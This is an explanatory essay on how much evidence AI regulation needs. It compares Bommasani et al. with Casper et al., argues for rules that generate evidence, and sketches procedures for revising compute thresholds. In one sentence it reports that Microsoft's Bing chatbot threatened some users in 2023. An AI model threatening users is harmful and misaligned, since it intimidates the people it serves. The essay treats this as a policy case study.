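*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high standard of evidence. When Governor Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 that year, he likewise said California's approach must be based on empirical evidence. A law that imposes large costs to prevent an imaginary danger leaves people worse off, and it may also use up the political support needed for better laws.

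*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and past data can't show the effects of something that hasn't happened yet.

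Critics of the 2024 article also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The critics object that five of the article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. The article was later updated with a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Those ties are worth knowing about, but they don't show that the article's argument is wrong.

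The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do (as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry), from process rules, which govern how they do it (as a nutrition labelling requirement does). They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Bommasani's high standard was for highly committal policies, and a duty to publish a test result is not one of them. In the California Report, he and his colleagues count historical comparisons, modelling and simulations as evidence alongside observed harm, and recommend rules that generate more evidence.

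The remaining disagreement is about bans, licences and long delays. Good evidence for these measures may not arrive until after a disaster. Here too, the standard of evidence should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a terrible outcome can justify a $2 million review without coming close to justifying a ban on all new models.

### Rules that produce evidence

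Both sides can support rules meant to gather evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments, reports on computing power, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In February 2025, they judged that the United States had fully achieved only one, a national institute for AI. California has since adopted versions of several others.

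Mandatory records would also stop companies from protecting themselves by keeping quiet about risks. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because an engineer's worried email can lose them a lawsuit years later. Casper and colleagues also propose letting courts compare a developer's records with its competitors', so that careless work stands out. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined allowed this.

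They call the downside of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That slightly understates it, because 15 separate duties would take up scarce experts' time, and unread reports are no help to anyone. But even a $2 million report on each of the 92 harmless models in the example would cost only $184 million, less than a fifth of the cost of delaying one model by a month.

A bigger weakness is that a government can use these rules as an excuse for doing nothing else, because it can always ask for another year of data. To prevent this, each rule should state which decision the evidence will inform and when officials will make it. For example, a law could require two years of reports on AI-led research and then oblige the regulator to set a threshold or explain publicly why none is needed.

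Developers worry that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is the point of collecting it. Their answer is fair as long as reassuring evidence can also lead to lighter rules.

### Deciding in advance when the number changes

Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its number. This matters for training compute because no number will work well if the link between compute and danger keeps weakening. Mehta suggests a review at least once a year, with a faster procedure for emergencies. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, and the same could apply to thresholds. A compute filter assumes that dangerous models need at least the threshold amount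 of compute, so finding a dangerous model below the threshold should trigger an immediate review.

The European Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, but the legislature still has to pass them, which is slow.

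A regulator with the power to act could publish rules such as these:

- Lower the compute filter if random testing finds a dangerous model below it.
- Raise the filter if testers examine 59 models in a row just above it and find none dangerous. They could then be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such models are dangerous.
- Replace the measure if another one that costs no more predicts danger better at two reviews in a row.

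Under these rules, one dangerous model is enough to lower the filter, but it takes 59 harmless ones to raise it. This imbalance is reasonable when crossing the filter only triggers a $200,000 test. For a threshold that delays releases, a regulator should want evidence from more than one dangerous model before lowering it, unless the danger is urgent.

Developers also need notice before a threshold is lowered, because a company that has planned a training run around the old one may have to find evaluators and improve its security. Six months would usually be enough. The regulator should publish the rules before it knows which models they will affect, because once a model is close to the threshold, its developer will want the threshold raised and its competitors may want it lowered.
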